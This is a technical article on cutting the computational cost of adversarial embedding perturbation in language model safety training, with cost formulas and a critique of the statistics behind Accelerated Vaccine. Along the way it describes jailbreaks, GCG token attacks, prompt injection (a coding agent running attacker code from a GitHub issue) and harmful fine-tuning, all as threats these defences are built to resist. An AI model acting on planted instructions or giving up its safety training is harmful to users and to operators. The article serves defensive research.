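# Reducing the computational overhead of adversarial embedding perturbation in language model training

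## What adversarial embedding perturbation is and what it defends against

Adversarial embedding perturbation trains a language model so that small disturbances of its internal vectors do not change how it behaves. During training, an algorithm adds a small shift to the vectors that represent the text, chosen to raise the training error as much as a size limit allows, and the model learns to give the right answer despite it. Researchers use the method to protect models against manipulated text and against later training that would undo their safety behaviour. Its drawback is that every search for a damaging shift takes extra computation.

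### How a language model turns text into numbers

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token is identified by its position in the vocabulary, and tokens with adjacent numbers have no more in common than any others. So the model first looks up each token in a table of vectors. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) represents this table as a matrix with one column per vocabulary entry. The column for a token is its embedding, and a prompt of ten tokens becomes ten vectors.

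These vectors go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which mixes information between token positions, and does some further arithmetic. The vector that an inner layer outputs for a token is called a hidden embedding. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) takes it at the output of each attention layer. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every possible next token.

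A forward pass is one run through all of this, from the embeddings to the probabilities and then to the loss, a number that is large when the model gives a low probability to the answer in the training data. A backward pass goes through the same layers in reverse and uses the chain rule to compute the gradient, which is, for each weight (each adjustable number in the model), how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. An ordinary training step is one forward pass, one backward pass and a small change to the weights in the direction opposite the gradient. The backward pass can also compute the gradient with respect to the embeddings. Adversarial embedding perturbation relies on this gradient because it gives the direction in which to push the embedding vectors to make the model do worse.

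### The min-max objective

Write e for the embeddings of a training example, y for the wanted output, f_w for the model with weights w, L for the loss and δ for the shift. Adversarial training looks for the weights that solve

min over w of the average over (e, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_w(e + δ), y) ]

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift and ε is the perturbation budget. The inner "max" is an attack: hold the weights fixed and find the allowed shift that hurts most. The outer "min" is training: change the weights so that even this worst case does little harm. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the training of robust image classifiers into this form, which they trace back through robust optimisation to the statistician Abraham Wald. Its appeal is that it comes with a guarantee. If the loss is small at the worst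 allowed shift, no allowed shift can fool the model. The guarantee has two conditions, though. It covers only shifts within the budget, and it holds only if the inner search really found the worst one, which nobody can ensure for a large neural network. A cheaper search puts more strain on that condition.

Each training step alternates between the two problems. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) computes the shift against a frozen copy of the weights, then treats it as a constant while the weights change. Miyato and colleagues say they were the first to apply adversarial training to a text model. Because a model can enlarge its embeddings until any shift of fixed size is negligible, they also rescaled the embeddings to a standard spread. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann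 and colleagues, 2024) instead sets the maximum size of the shift relative to the average size of each model's embeddings, at values from 0.05 to 0.1.

Another reason budgets from different papers are hard to compare is that *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) limits the length of the shift over the whole sequence, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues give every token its own limit.

The weights w can also be only some of the model's weights. Many experiments train low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the original weight matrices and learn a small correction to each as the product of two narrow matrices. This saves memory, but the forward and backward passes still run through the whole model.

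### One step and several steps

The inner problem has a simple approximate solution. For a small shift, the loss is close to a straight-line extrapolation:

L(e + δ) ≈ L(e) + g · δ

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings. Since L(e) does not depend on δ, the task is to make the product g · δ as large as possible with a vector no longer than ε. That product equals the two lengths multiplied together, times the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is largest when δ points the same way as g and spends the whole budget:

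δ = ε g / ‖g‖

Suppose an embedding had two coordinates, with gradient g = (3, 4) and ε = 0.5. The length of g is 5, so g/‖g‖ = (0.6, 0.8) and δ = (0.3, 0.4). The predicted rise in the loss is 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5. Shifting only the steeper coordinate by the same length, δ = (0, 0.5), gives a predicted rise of 2.0. A shift of that length at a right angle to the gradient, δ = (0.4, −0.3), gives a predicted rise of zero.

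Random noise is a poor substitute because of that last case, although it would need no search. Miyato and colleagues point out that in a high-dimensional space, an average noise vector is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. In their tests on a set of film reviews, every model trained with adversarial shifts beat every control model trained with random ones. Huang and colleagues tried the same swap on Llama-2-7B, a far larger model, and found no noise level that beat the gradient-based shift on both safety and task accuracy.

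The formula also applies to hidden embeddings, but it requires choosing how the layers share the budget. For example, two layers might have gradients of length 3 and 4 and a budget (here written ρ) of 0.5. Huang and colleagues divide by the joint length of all the gradients, which is 5, so the layers receive shifts of length 0.3 and 0.4. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, normalise each layer separately, so both layers receive shifts of length 0.5. The same ρ therefore produces a larger total perturbation in the second scheme, and the difference grows with the number of layers.

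The straight-line approximation gets worse as the shift grows, because the loss surface is curved. Projected gradient ascent therefore takes several smaller steps. (Most papers call it projected gradient descent, or PGD, even when it increases the loss.) It starts from some shift, computes the gradient at the shifted point, moves a distance α along it and, if the resulting shift is longer than ε, scales it back to length ε before repeating. To continue the example, suppose the gradient at the point shifted by (0.3, 0.4) is (4, 3), and α = 0.25. The step is (0.2, 0.15) and the sum is (0.5, 0.55), with length 0.74. Scaling back to 0.5 gives about (0.34, 0.37), so the shift has turned towards the new gradient without growing. Each repetition is one more search pass, and the number of repetitions, K, is called the number of inner steps.

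On image classifiers, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss levels off after a small number of PGD steps. They also restarted the search from 100,000 random points for each of several images and reached very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjecture that an attacker who has only gradients will not find much worse shifts than PGD does. This is good evidence for the small image networks they studied but weaker evidence for language models, where the number of steps, K, still varies widely. Xhonneux and colleagues use ten steps, while Huang and colleagues use one.

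### Why text defences shift vectors instead of words

The most direct defence against manipulated text would be to search for the worst text and train on it, but words can't be changed by small amounts. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "robust" as an example. One can replace a letter or substitute a near-synonym, but neither change is derived from the loss function, and neither is sure to raise the loss. The number of candidates also grows exponentially with sentence length. A sentence of m words with n possible substitutes for each has (n + 1)^m versions, so 20 words with ten substitutes each give about 7 × 10^20.

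It is unclear what counts as a "small" change to text. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, compares counting replaced tokens, counting edits and measuring distance in meaning, and notes that a paraphrase can be far from the original on the first two measures yet keep its meaning. Perturbing embedding vectors avoids these problems, because a vector's length is well defined and the gradient supplies a direction.

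An attack can change the text itself (a discrete attack) or shift the embedding vectors (a continuous attack). Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known discrete attack, appends a string of tokens to the prompt and improves that string by trial and error. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, computing one GCG attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations.

Real attackers mostly type text, however, so the defence is useful only if training against continuous attacks also protects against discrete ones. Zhu and colleagues call their embedding attacker "strictly stronger" than a text attacker, since it can reach points that correspond to no text. This seems too strong a claim when the budget is small, because a synonym's embedding may lie outside the allowed ball, and no shift of the existing vectors can reproduce the effect of appending tokens. Miyato and colleagues said they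 did not intend their method as a defence, because a shifted embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer.

So experiments have to show whether training on continuous attacks protects a model against discrete ones. Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on continuous attacks and found them much more robust to three discrete attacks, including GCG, though the test used only 40 harmful requests. Altinisik and colleagues had earlier compared the two kinds of training on sentiment classifiers, and found that training on changed text gave better robustness while training on shifted embeddings gave better accuracy on ordinary data. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), a later method called MixAT adds some discrete attacks to continuous training with a similar running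 time.

Fu and Wang offer the first theory of why the protection carries over. They prove an upper limit on a model's error under attack that falls as the embedding-space perturbation budget used in training grows. The proof covers linear transformers, which are simplified versions of real language models, solving linear regression problems. It helps explain the transfer, but this setting is very different from a chatbot refusing a dangerous request.

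### The four threats

Word substitution, the oldest relevant threat, targets classifiers, such as those that label reviews as positive or negative. The attacker replaces words with others of similar meaning until the label changes. Altinisik and colleagues cite a case in which accuracy on Yelp reviews fell by almost 90% when altered texts replaced the standard test set.

A jailbreak prompt is a request written to make a safety-trained model produce content it would normally refuse. Fu and Wang distinguish token-level attacks, in which an automated search adds or changes tokens, from prompt-level attacks, in which a person or another model rewrites the request. The attack success rate is the percentage of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants, so a lower rate is better for the defender.

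Defences against jailbreaks often change the inner problem. Xhonneux and colleagues look for the shift that makes a particular harmful answer most likely, rather than one that raises the loss on the safe answer. They then train the model to make that harmful answer less likely and to reply "Sorry, I can't do that". The mathematics is the same except that the search takes steps that lower the loss on the harmful answer.

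In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party rather than the user. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an attack in which someone plants instructions in data that the model processes, such as an email or a web page, even though the system has told the model which parts of its input to trust. The attack succeeds if the model completes the planted task. In one real incident cited in the paper, a coding agent read a specially written GitHub issue title and ran the attacker's code. The paper says that nobody had previously reported success with adversarial training against this threat, and attributes this to the computation needed to search over text. Its own defence does train on text, which another language model writes and refines.

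Unlike all of these, harmful fine-tuning changes the model's weights. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) contrasts it with jailbreaks, which interfere only while the model is in use. In the usual setting, a company lets customers fine-tune its safety-trained model on their own data, and a customer mixes harmful examples into an otherwise ordinary dataset. The company has to protect the model before seeing any of that data.

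The standard measure here is the harmful score, the percentage of a model's answers to malicious test prompts that a classifier labels unsafe. Huang and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of a sentiment task. The harmful score was 48.6 with no harmful examples in the mix, 55.2 with 10% and 60.0 with 20%. Accuracy on the sentiment task stayed between 94.2% and 94.8% throughout, so a company that checked only the task would not notice the increase in unsafe answers. Nearly half the answers were unsafe even without harmful data, and making 20% of the examples harmful added about 11 points.

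Training a model on perturbed embeddings may protect it against later changes to its weights, because changing the weights also shifts the embeddings. If an attention module multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and fine-tuning turns W into W + ΔW, the output becomes Wx + ΔWx, so the hidden embedding shifts by ΔWx. Huang and colleagues measured this drift and found that it grew with the share of harmful data, as the harmful score did. They conjecture that the drift breaks the alignment, and that a model trained to withstand such shifts will stay aligned more reliably. This correlation does not prove the conjecture, and the shift that most raises the loss during alignment may not resemble the one that a customer's data later produces.

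## Where the extra computation comes from

Each search pass runs the whole model but leaves the weights unchanged, so on its own it teaches the model nothing.

### Counting the passes

Vaccine, the method of Huang and colleagues, uses one inner step (K = 1), and each of its training steps runs as follows:

1. Run the batch forward through the model and compute the loss.
2. Run backward to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden embeddings.
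3. Scale that gradient to the size of the perturbation budget, which gives the shift.
4. Run the same batch forward again, adding the shift at each layer.
5. Run backward again, this time to get the gradient for the weights.
6. Change the weights.

Items 1 and 2 make up the search pass, and items 4 and 5 are an ordinary pass with the shift added. Item 3 is a rescaling and takes almost no computation. The step therefore needs two forward-backward pairs, where an ordinary step needs one. With K inner steps, the algorithm runs K search passes before the training pass, for a total of K + 1 pairs, or 11 when K = 10. More GPUs can split up each batch, but the search passes for one perturbation must run one after another because each starts from the shift that the previous one produced.

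### Arithmetic, time and memory

"Twice the cost" can refer to arithmetic operations, seconds or gigabytes, and one of these can double while another hardly changes.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard rule of thumb for counting arithmetic operations to adversarial training. If a model has N weights and processes D tokens, a forward pass takes about 2ND operations, since each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. An ordinary backward pass takes 4ND. Half of those operations compute how the loss depends on each layer's input, and the other half compute how it depends on each layer's weights. A search needs only the first half, so a search pass takes 2ND + 2ND = 4ND operations, compared with 6ND for an ordinary training pass. The ratio of the two, written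 c, is 2/3. For a model with 7 billion weights and a batch of 1,000 tokens, the search pass takes about 28 trillion operations and the training pass about 42 trillion.

LoRA increases the relative overhead of the search. The frozen original matrices need no weight gradients, so an ordinary training pass falls to about 4ND, while the search pass still takes 4ND, making c about 1. In full fine-tuning, c is also about 1 unless the programmer turns off weight gradients during the search, because a standard backward call computes them for every trainable weight.

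Latent adversarial training (LAT), which shifts the hidden embeddings at an inner layer, adds computation beyond the search for perturbations because it trains on the unperturbed batch as well as the perturbed one. He et al. estimate that eight search passes make up about two-thirds of LAT's arithmetic. By their formula, the remaining third comes to 14ND, so even without the search, LAT would take 2.3 times the computation of an ordinary full fine-tuning step.

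For time and memory there are direct measurements. Huang and colleagues timed Vaccine against ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with LoRA in their alignment experiments:

| Model | GPU | Ordinary step (s) | Vaccine step (s) | Time ratio | Ordinary memory (GB) | Vaccine memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | A100 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 2.1 | 17.35 | 17.42 |
| Llama-2-7B | A100 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 2.0 | 38.45 | 38.57 |
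| Vicuna-7B | A100 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 38.43 | 38.54 |
| OPT-1.3B | H100 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 1.8 | 5.59 | 5.60 |
| OPT-2.7B | H100 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 1.9 | 10.81 | 10.83 |
| OPT-6.7B | H100 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 1.9 | 25.47 | 25.49 |
| OPT-13B | H100 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 2.0 | 48.82 | 48.86 |

On Llama-2-7B, the time per step doubles, while memory rises by 0.12 GB, or 0.3%. The doubling matches the calculation for LoRA, where c is about 1.

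Memory use barely rises because the two passes run one after the other. A forward pass has to keep its intermediate results, which take up much of the memory, until the backward pass has used them. The search pass can release its results before the second forward pass begins. Only the shift has to stay in memory, and Huang and colleagues attribute the extra memory use to it. RepNoise, another defence against harmful fine-tuning, took 0.29 s a step on OPT-13B, not much more than Vaccine, but needed 76.0 GB. That leaves little room on an 80 GB card, whereas Vaccine will nearly always fit on a card that can run ordinary training.

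The H100 rows also show that training time is not proportional to arithmetic. OPT-13B has ten times the weights of OPT-1.3B, and so needs about ten times the arithmetic per token, yet its steps take only twice as long. A GPU working on small batches spends much of its time on fixed overhead. When He and colleagues cut LAT's arithmetic on Qwen2.5-3B by 41%, peak memory fell by 73.8% but measured time fell by only 12.7%. They attributed the small time saving to overhead such as launching GPU programs, synchronisation and moving data in memory. On the smaller Pythia-1.4B, arithmetic and time both fell by about 32%. A reduction in arithmetic therefore doesn't reliably predict the reduction in training time.

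### A formula for the cost

Suppose the algorithm searches for a perturbation once every τ training steps and trains normally in between. Over τ steps it does τ ordinary passes and K search passes, each costing c times as much as an ordinary pass. Dividing by τ gives the average cost of a step, in units of an ordinary step:

C = 1 + Kc/τ

In the expression 1 + Kc/τ, the 1 represents ordinary training and Kc/τ is the overhead. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, a Vaccine step took 1.93 times as long as an ordinary step, which gives c = 0.93. The table compares this with a ten-step search with c = 1.

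| Perturbation interval τ | Cost with K = 1, c = 0.93 | Cost with K = 10, c = 1 | Share of overhead saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.93 | 11 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.47 | 6 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.19 | 3 | 80% |
| 10 | 1.09 | 2 | 90% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 99% |

The last column is 1 − 1/τ, whatever the values of K and c. Searching at every tenth step saves 90% of the overhead, so a longer interval can save at most the remaining 10%. For Vaccine, going from τ = 10 to τ = 100 reduces the average computation per training step from 1.09 to 1.01 times that of an ordinary step. With a ten-step search, the same change saves nine-tenths of an ordinary step. Very long intervals are therefore worth considering mainly when each search takes a lot of computation. With a one-step search, even a small loss of protection could outweigh the remaining saving.

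The formula agrees well with the only long interval that can be checked closely, τ = 100, where Huang and colleagues measured a relative computation of 1.02. But it has no term for an extra training pass on unperturbed data, so it understates the computation LAT needs. It also doesn't account for memory. A GPU needs enough memory for the largest step, so a run that searches only once in 100 steps still needs enough for the search step.

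### Training times for text classifiers

Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, published training times for several embedding methods on one task, along with the number of inner steps each method used. They trained BERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews over seven passes through the data. The times have no stated unit, but their ratios are enough to work out the c that the formula would need with a search at every step:

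| Method | Inner steps (K) | Training time | Multiple of ordinary training | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 365 | 1 | – |
| DSRM | 1 | 883 | 2.4 | 1.42 |
| InfoBERT | 15 | 5,404 | 14.8 | 0.92 |
| FreeLB++ | 30 | 4,648 | 12.7 | 0.39 |

InfoBERT fits the formula. DSRM takes more time than one search pass can explain, so it presumably does other computation as well. FreeLB++, an extension of FreeLB with a larger perturbation budget, has an implied c of 0.39, well below the minimum of 2/3 that the arithmetic allows. Perhaps fixed overhead such as data loading makes up much of the ordinary training time, or the search ran for fewer than 30 steps in practice. The number of inner steps gives a good first estimate of training time but can't replace measuring it, since FreeLB++ used twice as many steps as InfoBERT and finished sooner.

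The extra steps did not clearly improve protection either. Under each of four attacks that alter words or characters, the BERT model trained with DSRM was at least as accurate as the one trained with FreeLB++, or one percentage point less accurate, and it took about a fifth of the time to train. The methods differ in more than K, and Formento and colleagues ran each experiment once, so this is weak evidence about the effect of the number of steps.

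The paper's own method, SemRoDe, changes words instead of shifting embeddings. Generating altered versions of 10% of the data took 537 and training took 694, for a total of 1,231, about a quarter of the time for FreeLB++. Searching over text can therefore take less time than a long search over embeddings when the classifier is small, each word has a limited set of substitutes, and only a tenth of the data is attacked.

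### Why searching over text costs far more for large models

The comparison reverses with large models and stronger text attacks. In *LOCALALIGN*, Gong, Wang and Liu (2026) considered running the discrete attack GCG inside the training loop as a defence against prompt injection. Ordinary fine-tuning took about 2.5 hours on two H100 GPUs, while they estimate that training with GCG would have taken about 31,928 GPU-hours.

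Two GPUs running for 2.5 hours use 5 GPU-hours, so the ratio is about 6,400, somewhat less than the "more than four orders of magnitude" that Gong and colleagues report. Dividing by 2.5 instead of 5 gives about 12,800, which may be where their phrase comes from. The ratio also relies on an estimate for a run that they considered impractical. An error of a factor of two would not change the conclusion, because a ten-step embedding search multiplies the computation needed for training by about 11, while this search over text would multiply it by thousands.

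The gap arises because tokens, unlike embeddings, can't move along a gradient. The gradient only roughly indicates which token swap will help, so GCG has to try many candidates at every step, and it needs many steps. R2D2 reduces the computation considerably by reusing old attacks from a pool that it refreshes. He and colleagues estimate that it still takes about 22 times as much arithmetic as LAT on Llama-3.1-8B.

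Embedding perturbation already takes less computation than text search, and the overhead that existing methods try to reduce is a factor of between 2 and about 15.

### When the overhead matters less

Doubling the time of a step matters little if the training is short and happens once. Huang and colleagues argue that this applies to Vaccine because a company aligns its model once, and every customer's fine-tuning job then starts from the same protected model.

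The Vaccine experiments aligned each model on 2,000 examples in batches of 5, with 50 passes through the data, for a total of 20,000 steps. At the Llama-2-7B speeds, ordinary alignment takes about two hours on one A100 and Vaccine takes about four. A customer's job of 1,000 examples, with 20 passes and the same batch size, has 4,000 steps and takes about 25 minutes if each step is as fast as in ordinary alignment. Spread over 100 such jobs, Vaccine's two extra hours add about 72 seconds to each job, or about 5%. Spread over 1,000 jobs, they add about 7 seconds to each.

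A defence that acts during fine-tuning adds computation to every job. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) compares five such defences on Qwen2.5-3B. The slowest, Lookahead Defense, took 3.16 s per step, 17% longer than the fastest, which took 2.71 s. An extra 17% on each of the 25-minute jobs would add up to more than Vaccine's two hours after about 29 jobs. This comparison covers only computing time, and the two kinds of defence may not protect equally well.

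The argument is weaker when alignment has to be run more than once. A company that aligns every new version of its model repeats the extra computation each time. So does a company that has to find a suitable perturbation budget by experiment. Huang and colleagues compared six values of ρ, and six full runs at these speeds would add 12 hours instead of two. With ten inner steps instead of one, those six runs would add about 120 hours.

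## Applying the perturbation once every fixed number of steps

The most direct way to cut the overhead is to search for a perturbation only at every tenth or hundredth step and train normally in between. Huang and colleagues tried this with their own defence, Vaccine, and reported that searching at every hundredth step protected the model almost as well as searching at every step. If that is right, nearly all of Vaccine's overhead is avoidable. But the claim comes from six training runs in a short appendix, and its value depends on how well Vaccine protects the model when it searches at every step.

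### Harmful embedding drift

Vaccine is based on the finding that fine-tuning shifts a model's hidden embeddings. To measure the shift, Huang and colleagues ran the alignment examples through an aligned Llama-2-7B before and after fine-tuning and compared the outputs of the attention layers. They call the length of the difference "harmful embedding drift".

As the share of harmful data grew, the drift and the loss on the alignment data both rose. The timing also suggests that the two are linked. In a fine-tuning run of about 4,000 steps, the drift of a model with standard alignment began to climb at around step 1,000, and its alignment loss followed at around step 1,500. A model aligned with Vaccine drifted less, and its alignment loss stayed low.

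The evidence supports only Huang and colleagues' more cautious conjecture about drift, not their statement in one place that drift causes broken alignment. A model with no safety training, and so no alignment to break, also drifts further as the share of harmful data rises, though less severely. The same changes to the weights could cause both drift and forgetting without one causing the other.

### The objective over all layers

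Vaccine trains the model to give safe answers while a shift disturbs the output of every attention layer. Write f_l for layer l, ε_l for the shift at that layer, and (x_i, y_i) for one of N alignment examples. The objective is

min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of (1/N) Σ L(f̃_L(… f̃_1(x_i) …), y_i), where f̃_l(e) = f_l(e) + ε_l

The symbol ε without an index stands for all the layers' shifts joined into one vector, and ρ limits the length of that vector. In this formula the maximum is outside the average, so strictly speaking the same set of shifts would have to apply to the entire dataset. In practice, the algorithm computes new shifts for each batch.

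Searching over all layers at once looks difficult, because a shift at layer 3 changes the input of layer 4 and of every layer after it. Huang and colleagues get around this by applying the straight-line approximation to one layer after another, which gives

shifted loss ≈ original loss + ε_1 · ∇_1 + … + ε_L · ∇_L

where ∇_l is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of layer l. The approximation leaves out every term in which shifts at different layers interact. What remains is a single product between ε and the joined gradient ∇ = (∇_1, …, ∇_L), so the best shift follows the same rule as for a single embedding:

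ε_l = ρ ∇_l / ‖∇‖

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so if all the gradients had the same length, a budget of ρ = 2 would give each layer a shift of length 2/√32, or about 0.35.

One backward pass supplies the gradients for all 32 layers, which is why the search needs only one forward-backward pair.

### How much Vaccine improves on ordinary alignment

Huang and colleagues ran their sentiment fine-tuning test on Llama-2-7B with both kinds of alignment. They calculated the harmful score from 500 test prompts and the accuracy from 500 test sentences.

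| Harmful share of fine-tuning data | Harmful score, ordinary | Harmful score, Vaccine | Reduction | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, Vaccine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6 | 42.4 | 6.2 | 94.2 | 92.6 |
| 1% | 49.8 | 42.2 | 7.6 | 94.4 | 92.6 |
| 5% | 52.6 | 42.8 | 9.8 | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| 10% | 55.2 | 48.2 | 7.0 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 56.6 | 3.4 | 94.2 | 95.0 |

Vaccine lowers the harmful score in every row, by 6.8 points on average, and lowers accuracy by at most 1.8 points. It still leaves more than 40% of the answers unsafe, and it helps least where the harmful share is highest. Huang and colleagues reply that a customer is less likely to get such a high share past ordinary screening. The advantage also narrows with more fine-tuning data, from 10.0 points with 1,000 examples to 6.0 points with 2,500 at a harmful share of 5%.

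The size of the effect varies with the customer's task. It was 11.0 points for sorting news articles and 13.8 for open-ended instructions, but only 3.4 for school mathematics problems. On the sentiment task, the smaller OPT-2.7B gained 5.6 points and Vicuna-7B gained 6.4.

When Huang and colleagues raised the perturbation budget ρ from 0.01 to 10, the harmful score fell from 54.4 to 44.2 and accuracy fell from 94.4% to 89.0%. The three smallest budgets, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, gave harmful scores of 54.4, 56.8 and 54.4, so a budget of 1 or less had no visible effect.

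A model with a low harmful score isn't always safe. Llama-2-7B without any safety training, fine-tuned on sentiment data alone, scored 34.2, lower than any model in the table. Huang and colleagues found that it had mostly learned to reply in one word. When asked how to blind someone temporarily, it answered "blind", which the classifier labeled harmless. The harmful score is therefore informative only alongside evidence that the model still answers properly.

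*Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which Huang co-authored, provides one partly independent check on Vaccine. It compared Vaccine with ordinary alignment again, using a different version of the alignment data and a shorter alignment run. With 10% harmful data, ordinary alignment scored 30.94 and Vaccine 23.75. The gap of 7.2 points is close to the original 7.0, although both scores are far lower than in the original experiment. At 20% the gap grew to 26.2 points, whereas in the original experiment it had shrunk. On Qwen2-7B there was no gap, since both scored under 3. So Vaccine usually helps, but how much depends heavily on the model and data.

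### Accelerated Vaccine, line by line

The version that searches less often is called Accelerated Vaccine. It takes the same inputs as Vaccine plus the perturbation interval τ. At each training step t, its pseudocode goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of alignment examples.
2. Run the batch forward and backward to get the gradients.
3. Check whether t is a multiple of τ.
4. If it is, compute ε_l for every layer and attach a forward hook to that layer. A forward hook is a small function that the software runs whenever the layer produces an output, and this one adds ε_l to the output.
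5. Run the batch forward and backward again with the hooks in place, and keep the new gradient.
6. If t is not a multiple of τ, skip items 4 and 5 and keep the gradient from item 2.
7. Hand the kept gradient to the optimiser, which changes the weights.

With τ = 1, this is plain Vaccine. With a larger τ, every step between searches is an ordinary training step with one forward-backward pair. The line for these steps shows the gradient with respect to the embeddings only, but the optimiser needs the gradient with respect to the weights. One backward pass can compute both, so this slip in notation doesn't change the amount of computation.

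Huang and colleagues tested four intervals. The table lists all their results and also shows the harmful score as a number of unsafe answers out of 500.

| Method | Harmful score | Unsafe answers | Accuracy (%) | Time per step (s) | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 59.20 | 296 | 94.40 | 0.12902 | 1 |
| Vaccine (τ = 1) | 50.40 | 252 | 92.40 | 0.24852 | 1.93 |
| Accelerated, τ = 100 | 51.00 | 255 | 95.20 | 0.13140 | 1.02 |
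| Accelerated, τ = 1,000 | 52.00 | 260 | 94.20 | 0.12956 | 1.004 |
| Accelerated, τ = 10,000 | 53.20 | 266 | 94.80 | 0.12934 | 1.002 |
| Accelerated, τ = 20,000 | 58.80 | 294 | 94.40 | 0.12902 | 1 |

The time saving is clear. At these speeds, an alignment run of 20,000 steps takes about 83 minutes with full Vaccine, 44 minutes with τ = 100 and 43 minutes without perturbation. The harmful score at τ = 100 is 0.6 points worse than full Vaccine's, a difference of three answers. Huang and colleagues call this surprising and conclude that a suitable interval maintains the defence.

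### How few steps the perturbation touches

The intervals seem longer when compared with Vaccine's alignment runs, which last 20,000 steps (50 passes through 2,000 examples in batches of 5). The longest interval, 20,000 steps, equals this run length, which is the only one given in the appendix.

| Interval τ | Perturbed steps | Share of all steps | Examples perturbed, at most | Vaccine's reduction retained |
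|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 100% | 2,000 (50 times each) | 100% |
| 100 | 200 | 1% | 1,000 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.1% | 100 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.01% | 10 | 68% |
| 20,000 | 1 | 0.005% | 5 | 5% |

The last column compares each score with the 8.8 points by which full Vaccine beat ordinary alignment in the same experiment.

Even these counts overstate the perturbation's effect at the longest intervals. Huang and colleagues used a warm-up, raising the learning rate (the size of the weight changes) from about zero to its peak over the first tenth of the run, and then lowered it back towards zero along a cosine curve. The one perturbed step at τ = 20,000 is the first step if the program counts from 0, or the last if it counts from 1. The learning rate is at or near zero in both cases, so the step changes almost nothing. The run amounts to a repeat of ordinary alignment, and its score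 of 58.80 is what one would expect from that.

The same reasoning applies to τ = 10,000. One of its two perturbed steps falls at the start or end of the run and has almost no effect. The other falls halfway through, when the learning rate is about 59% of its peak. The reported result would therefore mean that a single weight update, computed from five examples among nearly 20,000 ordinary updates, gave the model 68% of the protection of full Vaccine. This is hard to believe and suggests that the scores are too noisy to rank these models.

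### How precise the scores are

If a share p of n test prompts gets an unsafe answer, the score's standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.2 percentage points for p = 0.51 and n = 500. The difference between two such scores has a standard error √2 times as large, about 3.2 points, if the errors are independent.

The runs at τ = 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are 0.6, 1.6 and 2.8 points worse than full Vaccine, and each difference is less than one standard error. The differences could therefore be due to chance, but this doesn't establish that the three runs are as good as full Vaccine. For τ = 100, a 95% interval for the loss of protection runs from about −5.6 to +6.8 points. A loss at the upper end would be more than three-quarters of Vaccine's benefit.

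These calculations might somewhat overstate the uncertainty. All six models presumably answered the same 500 prompts, and comparing them prompt by prompt would cancel out part of the error, but Huang and colleagues published only the totals. The calculations also understate the uncertainty in another way, because they account for the choice of test prompts but not for randomness in training. Two runs with identical settings can produce different models, for example because the examples come in a different order.

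The paper reports several scores for what looks like the same setting, Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on the sentiment task with 10% harmful data, and their spread gives a rough idea of how large this second source of variation is. For ordinary alignment the scores are 55.20, 55.70 and, in the interval experiment, 59.20. For Vaccine they are 48.20, 48.90, 49.00 and 50.40. (A score of 55.70 would be 278.5 answers out of 500, so it must be an average or come from a different number of prompts.) The highest and lowest scores for ordinary alignment differ by 4.0 points, more than the 2.8-point difference between τ = 1 and τ = 10,000.

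The settings may not be identical, because the appendix doesn't name the model, the GPU or the share of harmful data. An ordinary step took 0.129 seconds in this experiment, compared with 0.37 seconds for Llama-2-7B on an A100 elsewhere in the paper, so the model or the hardware must have differed. Huang and colleagues mention experiments on an H100, a faster GPU, in the README file published with their code. The accuracy of 94.40% also matches their main result for ordinary alignment of Llama-2-7B with 10% harmful data. The experiment therefore probably used Llama-2-7B on an H100, but this is a guess.

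Compared with a baseline of 59.20, the score at τ = 100 is 8.2 points (2.6 standard errors) lower, which would be fairly good evidence of real protection, but compared with a baseline of 55.20, it is only 4.2 points (1.3 standard errors) lower.

NeurIPS, which published Vaccine in 2024, asks authors whether they report error bars or other information on statistical significance. Huang and colleagues answered yes because they had repeated the comparison across many attack settings. This is reasonable for Vaccine itself, which beat ordinary alignment at every share of harmful data, dataset size, task and model in the main comparisons. The same justification doesn't apply to Accelerated Vaccine, which they tested in a single setting, with one reported run for each interval.

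### Whether the old perturbation stays in place

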